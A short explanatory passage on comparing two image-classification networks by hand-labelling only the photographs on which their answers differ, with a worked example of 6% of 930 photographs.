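To test other, unlabelled photographs, the team can run both networks on all of them and label only those where the answers differ, because a photograph that gets the same answer from both networks cannot have changed from right to wrong. If the answers differ on 6% of 930 photographs, the team needs to label only about 56.
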